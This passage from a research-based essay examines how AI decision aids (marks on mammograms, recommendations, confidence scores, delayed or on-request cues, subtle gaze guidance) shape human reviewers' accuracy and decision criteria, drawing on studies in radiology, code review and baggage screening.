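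Earlier studies suggest that supporting text can both help and mislead readers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or retrieved passages. On claims that ChatGPT explained incorrectly, they were right 35% of the time with its explanation, 49% in the baseline condition and 54% with passages. But *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that plausible answers and supporting text that did not answer the question accounted for 60–65% of users' errors. Another 30–35% involved text that shared words with the question. In one case, the evidence contained the correct number of teams, 15, but a phrase that mentioned 30 misled many users.

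Whether evidence helps also depends on the raters. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who now had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and the display with labels and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) also found that bonuses had no consistent effect in the annotation experiment, where 2,784 people checked figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions.

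### Recommendations and the criterion

Stable overall accuracy can hide a change in how people decide, as it apparently did in the British mammography trial. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change by measuring people's criterion. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The sets included words that seemed to fit a theme but did not. Anyone who reported a theme also had to pick out the words that supported it. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's help came from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs, which were right 70% of the time.

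One group had no help, and the other four had different kinds of assistance. A negative number in the table means people required less evidence than the unaided group before reporting a theme.

| What the AI provided | Change in criterion (c) |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
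| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation significantly lowered the criterion, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it most. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people using different designs tended to make different errors. The recommendations saved time. People took 29 seconds per puzzle with a plain recommendation and 49 seconds when they explored evidence without one.

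People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while unaided people and those who only explored evidence did not. Every group became better at telling real themes from false ones, and the group without recommendations improved most. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but did not have a different criterion, so knowledge did not prevent the shift. The participants were members of the public, so these results provide little evidence about professionals.

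A lower criterion is not always worse, though Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". Unaided people were very reluctant to report a theme (c was about 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Anyone who followed the advice of an AI that reported themes more readily than they did would show the same shift. Separate results for puzzles where the AI recommended "yes" and "no" would show how much of the shift this explains.

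The result for exploration without a recommendation is also less certain than it looks. Its standard error is 0.06, so the true change could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the estimated effect of a plain recommendation. The experiment gives good evidence that recommendations change the criterion, but weaker evidence that exploration alone doesn't. It did not test highlights on their own. The condition without a recommendation comes closest, but people in it explored the material actively, whereas a highlight directs readers to a particular passage.

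### Who chooses what a reviewer sees?

People who check AI's work increasingly rely on the same AI or another one to choose what they look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs containing deliberate flaws. For some reviews, developers started with comments from ChatGPT, which they could keep, change or delete. They kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly focused on the places it had pointed to. Developers who started without these comments discussed much more varied parts of the code.

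The developers with ChatGPT's comments reported a greater number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. These comments stated what was wrong, so the high rate of agreement may reflect either persuasion or good comments. Even if every comment was correct, the narrower coverage matters because reviewers who start from the same comments are less likely to catch one another's oversights.

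An AI can also decide which items a person sees. Jain and colleagues' best arrangement accepted the software's label whenever its confidence was high and sent only the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people who saw search results and quotes. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the software alone to 91.3%. But the published figures imply that the software mislabelled about 236 sentences, about 125 of them with high confidence, so reviewers had no chance to correct more than half of its errors.

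People may be able to correct an AI in only a few cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected judgements from over 420 people, found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Choosing between the AI's judgement and the human one based on their confidence improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. An aid that makes reviewers agree with the AI on some of the items they could correct, or never shows them those items, removes much of what they could have contributed.

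A reviewer who sees only true statements, with no verdict attached, can still reach the conclusion that the selection favours. Thinking harder about the selected passages won't show her what the system left out. She can learn more by also checking a random sample of what it did not select. In Jain and colleagues' data, a random sample of 200 sentences from those the software was confident about would have contained about 15 errors.

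## Does it help to show the cue later, or only on request?

A mark cannot influence an answer that a reader gave before she saw it. Designers have therefore tried to protect her judgement by hiding the marks until she has examined the image alone. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the FDA requires American mammogram readers to work in this order. Some designs also forbid the reader to withdraw anything she has already reported, or show a mark only where she asks for one.

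| When marks appear | What the reader does | What this prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Searches and judges with the marks in view | Nothing | Marks draw her away from unmarked areas, and marks or their absence sway any of her judgements |
| After a first answer, which she may revise | Searches alone, answers, sees the marks, then keeps or changes her answer | Marks affecting her first search or first answer by where they fall | She searches less or demands more evidence because marks are coming, then changes her answer in either direction |
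| After a first answer, with reported findings protected | The same, but she may only add findings | A missing mark making her withdraw a finding | She holds back doubtful findings until she sees the marks, and marks persuade her to add others |
| Only where she asks | Searches alone, clicks on a suspicious spot and sees whether the software marked it | Marks drawing her eyes to a place or away from it | Marks and missing marks sway her judgement of every spot she asks about |

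### Answering first

Kunar compared immediate and later marks in an experiment with 20 people who had no training in mammography. In each condition they searched 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 had a cancer pasted in. Of these cancers, 60 had a red box around them, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. In one condition the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, participants first said whether there was a cancer, then saw the image again with its box, if it had one, and answered a second time.

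Participants missed 21% of cancers when the boxes appeared later and 29% when they appeared immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with the box in the wrong place. Timing made no significant difference when a cancer had no box. When the box was in the right place, participants missed more cancers with later boxes (11%) than with immediate ones (6%).

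That last result is odd, because everyone saw every box under both arrangements. Kunar suggests that a box is easier to disregard when it appears late, and that people who have committed to an answer tend to dismiss evidence against it. People didn't reconsider for long, as their second answer took half a second on average, compared with one and a quarter seconds for the first.

Kunar's explanation for the gain with misplaced boxes is less convincing. On this account, participants who had seen no cancer took the box as a sign that the software had found one, and changed their answer to "yes". This counted as a hit because participants didn't have to point to the cancer. But participants who trusted the boxes this way should also have raised more false alarms over boxes on healthy images, and they did not. It seems more likely that participants had already found some of these cancers before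 a misplaced box could distract them, and then stuck to their answer. Signal detection measures don't settle the matter. With later boxes, the criterion (c) was lower and discriminability (d′) was about the same. Kunar calls this puzzling, because a lower criterion should also have increased false alarms.

Whether the delay reduces misses overall depends on how often the aid is right. Kunar's published averages imply that showing the boxes later would cause more misses than it prevents if the aid correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of cancers, depending on how Kunar averaged across the three kinds of image. The version of ImageChecker that Gilbert and colleagues used had marked 94% of the cancers that readers originally found at that screening. With an aid that good, Kunar's participants might have done better with the boxes in view from the start. This assumes they would have treated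 a better aid the same way, which is doubtful because people search less beyond a cue they have learned to trust.

### Protecting findings from withdrawal

Kunar's participants and the seven radiologists in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* could change their answers in either direction. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman, then saw the software's marks and scores and could add or remove areas of concern. In the British trial of ImageChecker, readers could add recalls but not withdraw them after seeing the marks.

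To see what such a rule achieves, suppose a reader studies 1,000 findings that each have a 10% chance of being cancer and 1,000 that each have a 3% chance, so that 130 of the 2,000 are cancers. As in the earlier example, she recalls a woman if the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 20% of benign findings.

| Arrangement | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled |
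|---|---|---|
| No aid | 100 | 900 |
| Marks after a first answer, free revision | 117 | 374 |
| Marks after a first answer, recalls protected | 127 | 1,094 |
| The same, but she recalls nobody until she has seen the marks | 117 | 374 |

When she can revise freely, she drops the more suspicious unmarked findings and adds the less suspicious marked ones. Protecting her initial recalls keeps the ten cancers she would have dropped, but she also recalls 720 more healthy women. The aid can then only increase recalls, which a service with limited capacity may find hard to accept.

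The last row shows that a raised threshold can completely defeat the rule. She never withdraws anything, but the outcome is the same as with free revision. A service could check for this by comparing her first answers with her answers in sessions without the aid. If she recalls fewer women when marks will follow, she has either raised her threshold or searched less carefully.

### The safety net

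Du-Crow and colleagues tested whether people search less carefully at first when they know a cue will follow. In their 2019 experiment, 52 non-experts looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in synthetic images, once without an aid and once knowing that marks would appear after their own search. Eye tracking of 48 of them showed that they covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did without an aid. After seeing the marks, they found more of the marked clusters than they did unaided, and not significantly fewer of the unmarked ones. They may have made up for some of the lost search when they looked again.

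Kunar argues that the results with later boxes weaken this safety-net objection, since people missed fewer cancers when they searched alone first. But the experiment only compared later boxes with immediate ones. Without an unaided condition, it can't show whether expecting boxes later makes the first search worse. In Gommers's study, radiologists did cover less of the breast before asking for the AI's marks than they did when reading without AI.

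Showing the cue later can also make an aid's measured benefit too large, because readers may search less thoroughly when they expect marks to follow. Suppose a reader finds 70 of 100 cancers without the aid. When she knows that marks will follow, she finds 65 in her first search and 72 after seeing the marks. A trial that compares her answers before and after the marks would show a gain of seven cancers, although she found only two more than she did without the aid.

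### Marks only where the reader asks

If readers miss cancers mainly by misjudging them, a designer might leave the search to the readers. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, tested an aid that hid its marks until the reader clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had found something there, it outlined the area and showed a score for how suspicious it was. The researchers explain that the system "aims to improve only interpretation and recall decisions" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*). This is the opposite of a search-only cue, because the aid gives the reader information about places she has found but never points her to a new one.

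Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with the on-request aid and once with ordinary marks that appeared after a first reading. Their score, a partial area under a curve, is roughly the average share of cancers that a reader locates correctly while falsely recalling up to 20% of healthy women. It was 0.57 in unaided reading, stayed the same once ordinary marks appeared, and rose to 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009 versus unaided reading).

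AuntMinnieEurope also gives the readers' sensitivity as 91% (73 of 80 cancers) with marks on request and 84% (67 of 80) with ordinary marks. These figures more likely describe how many cancers the software itself detected at two settings, because twelve readers judging 80 cancers would give 960 verdicts, not 80, and the ordinary marks appeared only on regions that scored above a threshold. The partial areas are therefore a better guide to what the readers gained.

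Hupse and colleagues think that readers benefited partly because they clicked on only a few places, so most of the software's false marks stayed hidden. But the ordinary marks carried no scores, so the gain may have come from the scores, and readers might have done as well with scored marks in view from the start. The unaided results came from the first stage of the sessions with ordinary marks. If readers searched less carefully then because they knew marks were coming, the comparison with unaided reading overstates the benefit of asking for marks. Health Imaging's *Asking for help* adds that the benefit varied widely among the 12 readers, and that the more experienced ones gained little or nothing.

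An earlier study of on-request marks found a larger gain. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), average sensitivity at low false-positive rates rose from 25.1% to 34.8%.

### Why asking did not help everyone

Non-experts did not benefit from a similar aid in *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020). About 40 people searched synthetic images for calcium clusters, with and without the option of clicking on a suspicious spot to see whether the software had marked it. The software marked 90% of the clusters and an average of two harmless spots per image, and gave each mark a confidence score. Participants found 65.7% of clusters with the aid and 67.3% without it, and raised about as many false alarms either way.

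Du-Crow and colleagues offer the obvious reason that people cannot ask about a target they have not seen. Their images had no anatomy to suggest where a cluster might be, whereas a radiologist knows which parts of a breast to treat with suspicion. The kind of target may also matter. A mass can remain ambiguous after a long look, so a second opinion is useful, but the main difficulty with a cluster in artificial noise may be noticing it. An on-request aid can't reduce search errors, and it can help with a recognition error only if something about the spot makes the reader click on it.

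The aid changed people's decisions but did not improve their accuracy. The researchers assigned confidence scores to the false marks at random, and participants saw a score only after choosing to click on the spot. They were still more likely to report a target when a false mark had a high score. Differences in where they looked or how suspicious the spots were can't explain this, because neither was related to the score. A high score may have led some participants to look again more closely, but a closer look at a harmless spot should not have made them more likely to report it. This is unusually clear evidence that an aid can sway people's judgment of something they have already found, though it concerns scores rather than plain marks.

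Participants acted on 68% of the false marks they uncovered, compared with 14% in the 2019 experiment, where marks appeared automatically. Part of this difference is expected because people clicked on spots that already looked suspicious to them. They also uncovered only 10 or 11 false marks each, whereas people in the earlier experiment looked at 48. When a click brought up no mark, participants reported a target there only about 3% of the time. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that participants took the missing mark as reassurance. This reassurance was usually correct because most of these places were harmless, but the software had no marks for a tenth of the clusters, and anyone who clicked on one of those would have been falsely reassured.

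In a second experiment, every image came with the on-request aid, and half the images also had an overall score from 1 to 10. People spent longer on images with high scores and raised more false alarms on them, but did not find significantly more clusters.

People may also not ask for the cue. In another experiment by Kunar, participants first judged each mammogram without cues and could then choose to see it with any box. They did so on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer.

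| | Boxes from the start | Boxes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

They missed more cancers with boxes on request, mainly because they often did not look at correct boxes. They also avoided many false alarms by not looking at incorrect boxes. But when they did ask for a box, they raised more false alarms over incorrect ones than when boxes appeared automatically. A box may have been more persuasive to someone who had asked for it, or people may just have asked when they were already unsure.

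People missed 21% of cancers when boxes appeared after their first answer and 32% when boxes appeared only on request, so Kunar recommends showing them after a first answer. But these figures come from separate experiments. In the on-request experiment, many participants answered too fast to have searched at all, and Kunar discarded 14% of the data as too fast or too slow. In the other experiment, Kunar urged people to take their time, which may have reduced misses by itself.

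### Does answering first make people resist advice?

Kunar's participants missed more of the cancers that the cues correctly marked when they had already committed to an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's estimate for each finding along with the image, while others saw it only after recording provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful.

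The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that agreed with it more did only slightly better, because its members also followed the AI's mistakes. Giving a first answer without the AI seems to have protected the other group from bad advice by making its members less responsive to all advice. The timing made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists look for these with particular care whatever the AI shows.

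Not all later experiments fit this pattern. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who consulted a diagnostic AI after forming their own hypotheses with physicians who used it throughout. Accuracy was about the same, but the physicians who consulted the AI afterwards agreed with it more. This is possibly because they were proposing diagnoses rather than answering yes or no, so someone who had written a short list could add the AI's suggestion without admitting that the list was wrong. Physicians who work alongside the AI can also question it and explore other possibilities before settling on an answer.

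*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that answering first made people seek more advice. In the study, 130 people tried two well-known puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. One group had no help, one could consult ChatGPT immediately, and one answered alone before being allowed to consult it. The group that answered first asked ChatGPT 52 questions, compared with 26 from the group with immediate access, which was nearly the same size. Those who answered first got 38% right on their own and 67% after they could consult ChatGPT, compared with 49% for people with immediate access and 33% for people without help.

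Trying a puzzle alone first may have made people realise that they needed help. If so, a first attempt would be a remedy for the low uptake that Kunar observed. However, these people also had two attempts at each puzzle while the others had one, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the puzzle again. Because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, the experiment shows that a first attempt can increase the use of good advice, but it doesn't show whether a first attempt protects people from bad advice.

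A cue shown later can still influence people who have already answered. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals assessing pathology images shifted their initial estimates towards the AI's, whether or not it was accurate. They still gave more weight to their own assessments, but they moved further than people usually do when advised by another person. Time pressure strengthened the shift, while those who had been more confident in their own judgement seemed less inclined to defer. Moving an estimate partway along a scale may be easier than reversing a yes-or-no answer.

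Seeing the AI's opinion first doesn't always lead to deference either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already annotated. They could accept, dismiss or add to the annotations. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They may have trusted the AI less, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Starting with the AI still led to more recalls. At a realistic cancer rate, an estimated 20.8% of women would be recalled, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist went first.

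These experiments differ in too many ways for timing alone to explain their conflicting results. *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* (EMJ, 2026) lists the timing of AI output among the factors researchers still want tested systematically.

### Time and effort

Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find no increase in reading time when radiologists judged every image twice. This may be because the radiologists changed so little on the second look. Marks shown on request also added little time. In the 2010 mammography study, a case took 85.9 seconds with them and 84.7 without. Du-Crow's participants took about a second longer per image, which was not a significant difference.

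Results for AI in general vary more. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* reports a randomised study of 911 adults who had lung scans in routine practice, in which AI did not shorten reading. Two studies of brain aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) found opposite effects. Two radiologists took about 15 seconds longer with AI in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, while average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. All three studies compared reading with and without AI, so they don't show whether reading is faster when AI results appear early or late.

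Total reading time can also stay the same when the first search gets shorter, if the reader spends the time she saved on checking marks. Software can require an answer before it shows the marks, but a hurried reader can enter "no" after a glance. She then makes her real decision with the marks in view, much as if they had been there from the start.

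## Can the cue itself be made to say less about the answer?

A reader can learn as much from a late mark as from an early one. Designers can also change the cue itself so that it still helps her find targets but gives her less reason to judge them differently. The table lists several designs, starting with the one that reveals most about the answer.

| Cue | What a viewer can learn from it | Evidence |
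|---|---|---|
| Graded marks | Where targets may be and how probable each one is | Laboratory tests |
| Plain marks | Where targets may be and, from the number of marks, whether there are any | Laboratory and hospital studies |
| A message about the whole image | Whether there is probably a target, but not where | Laboratory tests |
| The same number of marks on every image | Which places are most suspicious | Calculation only |
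| Faint flickers that guide the eyes | Nothing that most viewers notice | Small tests with novices |
| Feedback on the viewer's own gaze | Where she has already looked | Laboratory tests, mostly without benefit |
| Marks only on findings she has not reported | Nothing about the findings she has reported | Proposal only |

### Graded marks

A plain mark appears wherever the software's suspicion score exceeds a threshold. A graded mark also shows how high the score is, so it usually reveals more about the answer, but it can reveal less than a plain mark in cases that are hard for the software.

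Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain and graded alarms on X-rays of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item such as a knife. The plain alarm said "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags the software was less sure about. The software also drew a red rectangle around any item it detected. The table, calculated from Zhou's settings, shows how strong each message was as evidence when the software was right 80% of the time.

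| Alarm | Message | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Danger | 4.0 | 63% |
| Plain | Safe | 0.25 | 10% |
| Graded | Danger | 7.9 | 77% |
| Graded | Warning | 1.8 | 44% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 0.58 | 20% |
| Graded | Safe | 0.12 | 5% |

The likelihood ratios for "Warning" and "Possible safe" are closer to 1, which is neutral, than those for either of the plain messages. A screener with the graded alarm therefore has more reason to follow the software's high-confidence messages and less reason to follow its low-confidence ones.

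Zhou tested 18 students, six at each of three levels of reliability. When the software was right 70% or 80% of the time, students' discriminability (d′) was similar with the two alarms. At 90%, students did better with the plain alarm. With the graded one, their average d′ was 1.87, well below the software's 2.56 alone. But with only six people at that level, one or two who misunderstood the extra messages could have changed the result a lot.

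Earlier laboratory experiments favoured graded marks. Volunteers saw six clusters of coloured dots. At most one cluster was a target, which had slightly redder dots. A simulated aid used a separate signal that the volunteers could not see, so its marks always added information. In one condition, it drew a grey ring around any cluster whose signal was above a threshold, which marked 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. In another, it drew a turquoise ring around every cluster, with a stronger colour the more likely the cluster was to be a target.

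In the first experiment, with 15 volunteers, people told targets from non-targets better with graded rings (p = 0.017) and took no longer. In a second experiment, with 12 people, the advantage was weaker and was about the same whether half or a tenth of the displays contained a target. In a third experiment, with 15 people, the aid graded only the clusters that a plain aid would have marked. People still did better than with plain marks (p = 0.036), and not significantly worse than when the aid graded every cluster. They seem to have benefited mainly from learning which marks to take seriously.

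With only six clusters in plain view, there was little to search for, so the grades must have helped mainly with decisions. The same may be true of the scores in Gommers's study of radiologists. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. Adding grades to a cue may well improve accuracy, but it also increases the cue's influence on decisions.

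### Definite and tentative messages

Rewording a cue can change its influence even when the evidence stays the same. Patterson and Kunar showed this in *The message matters*, using messages beside a mammogram instead of marks on it. They ran four experiments with 152 non-experts in total, each of whom took part in only one. Everyone viewed 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

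Flagged images carried the message "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. With each wording, one group saw no message on the remaining images, while another saw the opposite message, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". In all four experiments, a flag doubled the odds of cancer and the lack of one halved them. Only 18% of images marked "Cancer Present" had a cancer, compared with 5% of images without a flag.

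Participants still responded to the wording. The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger with definite messages than with tentative ones, and larger when every image had a message. The criterion (c) followed the same pattern. Their response may have been reasonable, because they knew only that the software was sometimes wrong and might have taken definite wording as a sign that it was usually right. An explicit "Cancer Absent" also seems to reassure people more than no message, although both were equally strong evidence here. Leaving unflagged images without a message might therefore limit false reassurance, though a blank sheet also reassured readers in the British trial.

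Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared on flagged images and the others had no message, although this was not the message with the least influence. False alarms were similar in all four experiments. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on flagged images, participants missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this. They had no group without messages, so the results don't show whether any version was better than no aid.

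### Whether there is a target, and where

A cue about the whole image is nearly the opposite of a search-only cue, because it helps a viewer judge whether a target is present but doesn't show her where to look. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared such cues with cues that mark a location. In their study, 140 people searched X-rays of cabin bags for prohibited items. Twenty had no help. The others had a cue showing the item's exact location, a cue saying that the bag contained a prohibited item, or a free choice between these cues and none. The software was highly reliable for some participants and less reliable for others.

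People detected prohibited items better and answered faster when cues showed the location. Letting them choose the kind of help brought no benefit, because they chose by preference. More reliable software improved performance and increased trust.

The result is good evidence that people searching a cluttered bag benefit from knowing where to look. But a cue to an item's location also implies that the bag contains one, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a location to a cue about presence. It doesn't test a cue that gives location alone, which would have to appear on every bag, whether or not the software detected a possible item.

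### Always marking three places

Suppose software divides each image into 20 places and always marks the three most suspicious. Of 1,000 images, 100 contain one target each, and the software marks 90 of these targets. Because every image has three marks, a reader learns nothing from the number of marks about whether an image contains a target.

But each mark is still evidence that the marked place contains a target. Targets appear in 90 of the 3,000 marked places (3%) and in 10 of the 17,000 unmarked places (0.06%). The marks can also give the reader a reason to stop searching early. If she checks all three marked places and correctly rules them out, the chance that the image contains a target falls from 10% to about 1%.

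A designer could weaken this evidence by making the marks less accurate, but the marks would then help less with search. Suppose the reader has time to check six places, and checks the three marked ones and three others chosen at random.

| Share of targets marked | Odds of a target at a marked place | Odds at an unmarked place | Share of targets she looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Multiplied by 6.2 | Divided by 8.5 | 92% |
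| 50% | Multiplied by 3.4 | Divided by 1.7 | 59% |
| 15% (random marks) | Unchanged | Unchanged | 30% |

Without any marks, she would also look at 30% of the targets. The less a cue reveals about where targets are, the less it helps search. These odds apply before she looks at a place. After she looks, the mark may be neutral if the target is clear.

Fixing the number of marks at three per image also has drawbacks. The 900 images without a target would have 2,700 false marks in total, and an image with four targets would always have at least one left unmarked. A reader might also see that all three marks lie on obviously normal tissue and conclude that the software had found nothing better to mark.

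The yellow squares in the letter experiments avoided these problems because they surrounded every letter, but a mammogram isn't divided into separate items. If software marked every patch of tissue, the marks would not help the reader.

### Guiding the eyes without a visible mark

A viewer cannot deliberately count a cue as evidence if she doesn't notice it. In *Subtle Gaze Direction* (2009), Bailey, McNamara and colleagues developed a way to guide people's eyes with flickers that most people don't notice. The method relies on the difference between central vision, which is sharp but covers only a small area, and peripheral vision, which is blurred but responds quickly to change.

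The software alternately brightens and darkens a spot about a centimetre wide, ten times a second, just strongly enough for peripheral vision to detect it. An eye tracker follows the viewer's gaze, and the software stops the flicker when her eyes start to move towards the spot. The brain suppresses vision during such rapid movements, so by the time her eyes arrive, she sees only the original image.

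Bailey and colleagues asked ten people to rate the quality of 40 pictures. For five of the people, the software added flickers to parts of the pictures that viewers would normally ignore. Their eyes began moving towards about 75% of the flickering spots within half a second. In 69% of cases, their gaze came within five centimetres of the spot, close enough to see it fairly sharply. Only one person reported noticing anything unusual.

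However, people who saw the flickers gave the pictures an average rating of 6.2 out of 10, compared with 7.1 from the others. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the flickers drew attention to dull areas and left less time for interesting ones. If so, the flickers changed people's opinions by changing what they looked at, as selective highlights can in a text. The evidence is weak because each group had only five people, so one group may just have been harder to please, and because the statistical test treated all 400 ratings as independent.

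In *Subtle Gaze Manipulation for Improved Mammography Training* (2012), Sridharan, Bailey and colleagues applied the method to mammograms. They recorded an expert radiologist's eye movements over the images, then used flickers to lead novices' eyes along the same path. Live Science's *Mammogram Readers Could Take a Cue from Film-Making* reports the results for 20 novices in four groups.

| Guidance | Mammograms read correctly |
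|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Along a random path | 54% |
| Along the expert's path | 65% |
| To the abnormal areas | 69% |

Random guidance made little difference, so the flickers evidently helped because of where they led people. Most participants did not notice them. But Live Science describes all 65 images as having known abnormalities, so we can't tell from these figures whether guidance also increased false alarms on healthy images. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Visual nudge improves accuracy of mammogram readings*, novices still did better after the guidance stopped. They no longer had cues to follow, so this part of the gain must have come from something they had learned.

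People whose eyes are guided to the right place may still miss what is there. In *Towards expert gaze modeling and recognition of a user's attention in realtime*, Castner, Geßler and colleagues (2020) guided 27 people without dental training around dental X-rays, using a visible version of the method. A translucent yellow circle showed where to look, then shrank to a thin ring when the person's gaze arrived, so that it did not hide the tooth. Participants' eyes followed the circles, and they found the circles helpful, but they detected barely more abnormalities. The researchers had expected this, because novices lack the knowledge to interpret what they see. In *Impact of subtle gaze direction on short-term spatial information recall*, Bailey, McNamara and colleagues likewise caution that people may look at a place without fully processing or remembering it.

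Cindy Grimm, one of the inventors of subtle gaze direction, has proposed combining it with detection software. The software would flag every suspicious area, and flickers would make sure radiologists looked at each one. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would change radiologists' judgements. They could not cite a mark as a reason for suspicion, but they might still give more weight to a place that had attracted their eyes.

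### Is it acceptable to guide people without their knowledge?

Bailey and colleagues told participants that the study was about eye movements and judgements of image quality, but did not mention the flickers. An ethics board had approved the experiment, and the participants had little to lose. Radiologists, however, are responsible for their decisions. If faulty software kept drawing a radiologist's eyes away from cancers, she wouldn't know it was happening, so she couldn't correct for it or report it.

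Bailey and colleagues also suggest using the method in advertising, to lead viewers quickly to product information. This is harder to defend than guiding a radiologist to a possible cancer, because the advertiser may want something that viewers don't, and viewers can't resist an influence they don't notice.

A hospital could tell its radiologists that the software guides their eyes, let them switch it off, and record every flicker for later review. This would remove much of the objection, since they would have agreed to the guidance even if they did not notice each flicker. A radiologist who could not tell which places the software had flagged could not be reassured by the lack of a flag on a particular shadow. But if she knew that the software would lead her to anything suspicious, she might search less carefully. People who expect flickers may also notice them more easily, and the published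 tests used people who did not expect them.

### Feedback from the viewer's own gaze

Software can also base a cue entirely on where the viewer has looked, so that the cue contains no second opinion about the image. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tried this with radiologists looking for lung nodules. Radiologists often look for a long time at nodules they fail to report, so the researchers circled the places where each radiologist's gaze had lingered and showed them the image again. Radiologists performed better with this feedback than without it.

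The circles may have helped in more than one way. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* cites evidence that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than where they correctly detect one. A long gaze is therefore a clue to a missed abnormality, even though the radiologist has not consciously used it. A circle can also make a nodule easier to see because, according to *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition*, it shuts out distracting anatomy and keeps the eyes on the relevant features.

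Later tests of gaze feedback have been disappointing. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments that varied the form of the feedback, the type of scene and how often targets appeared, none of which produced a reliable benefit. Peltier and Becker, in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, marked the areas people had already searched to encourage them to search the rest. Castner and colleagues describe a similar attempt, in which colouring the areas people had or hadn't looked at improved neither accuracy nor speed. They point out that this approach assumes people will detect a target once they look at it.

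These results don't necessarily contradict the 1990 study. Kundel and colleagues sent radiologists back to a few places they had already examined, whereas feedback on coverage encourages people to look somewhere new. The 1990 cues succeeded, but they gave radiologists another chance to interpret what they had seen, so they didn't work through search alone.

### Fitting the aid to the reader

Alberdi and colleagues have proposed several changes to when marks appear and how readers treat them, but these remain untested. One proposal is to tune the software to the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if it then marks fewer cancers overall. Suppose that readers miss 4 of 80 easy cancers and 12 of 20 hard ones, or 16 in total. Also assume that, within each group, the software is as likely to mark a cancer that readers would miss as one they would find.

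| | Ordinary software | Tuned software |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers marked | 72 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Hard cancers marked | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Marked cancers that readers would have missed | about 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

The tuned software marks 64 cancers instead of 80, but more of its marks are useful. It doesn't necessarily influence decisions less. If both versions mark 20% of benign findings, a missing mark on a finding that resembles an easy cancer cuts the odds of cancer to one eighth before tuning and one half after. On a finding that resembles a hard cancer, it cuts the odds to three quarters before tuning and one quarter after. Tuning therefore makes a missing mark stronger evidence against cancer in the cases where readers are most likely to need help. To help with search specifically, designers would have to tune the software to cancers that readers don't look at, not to all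 the cancers they miss.

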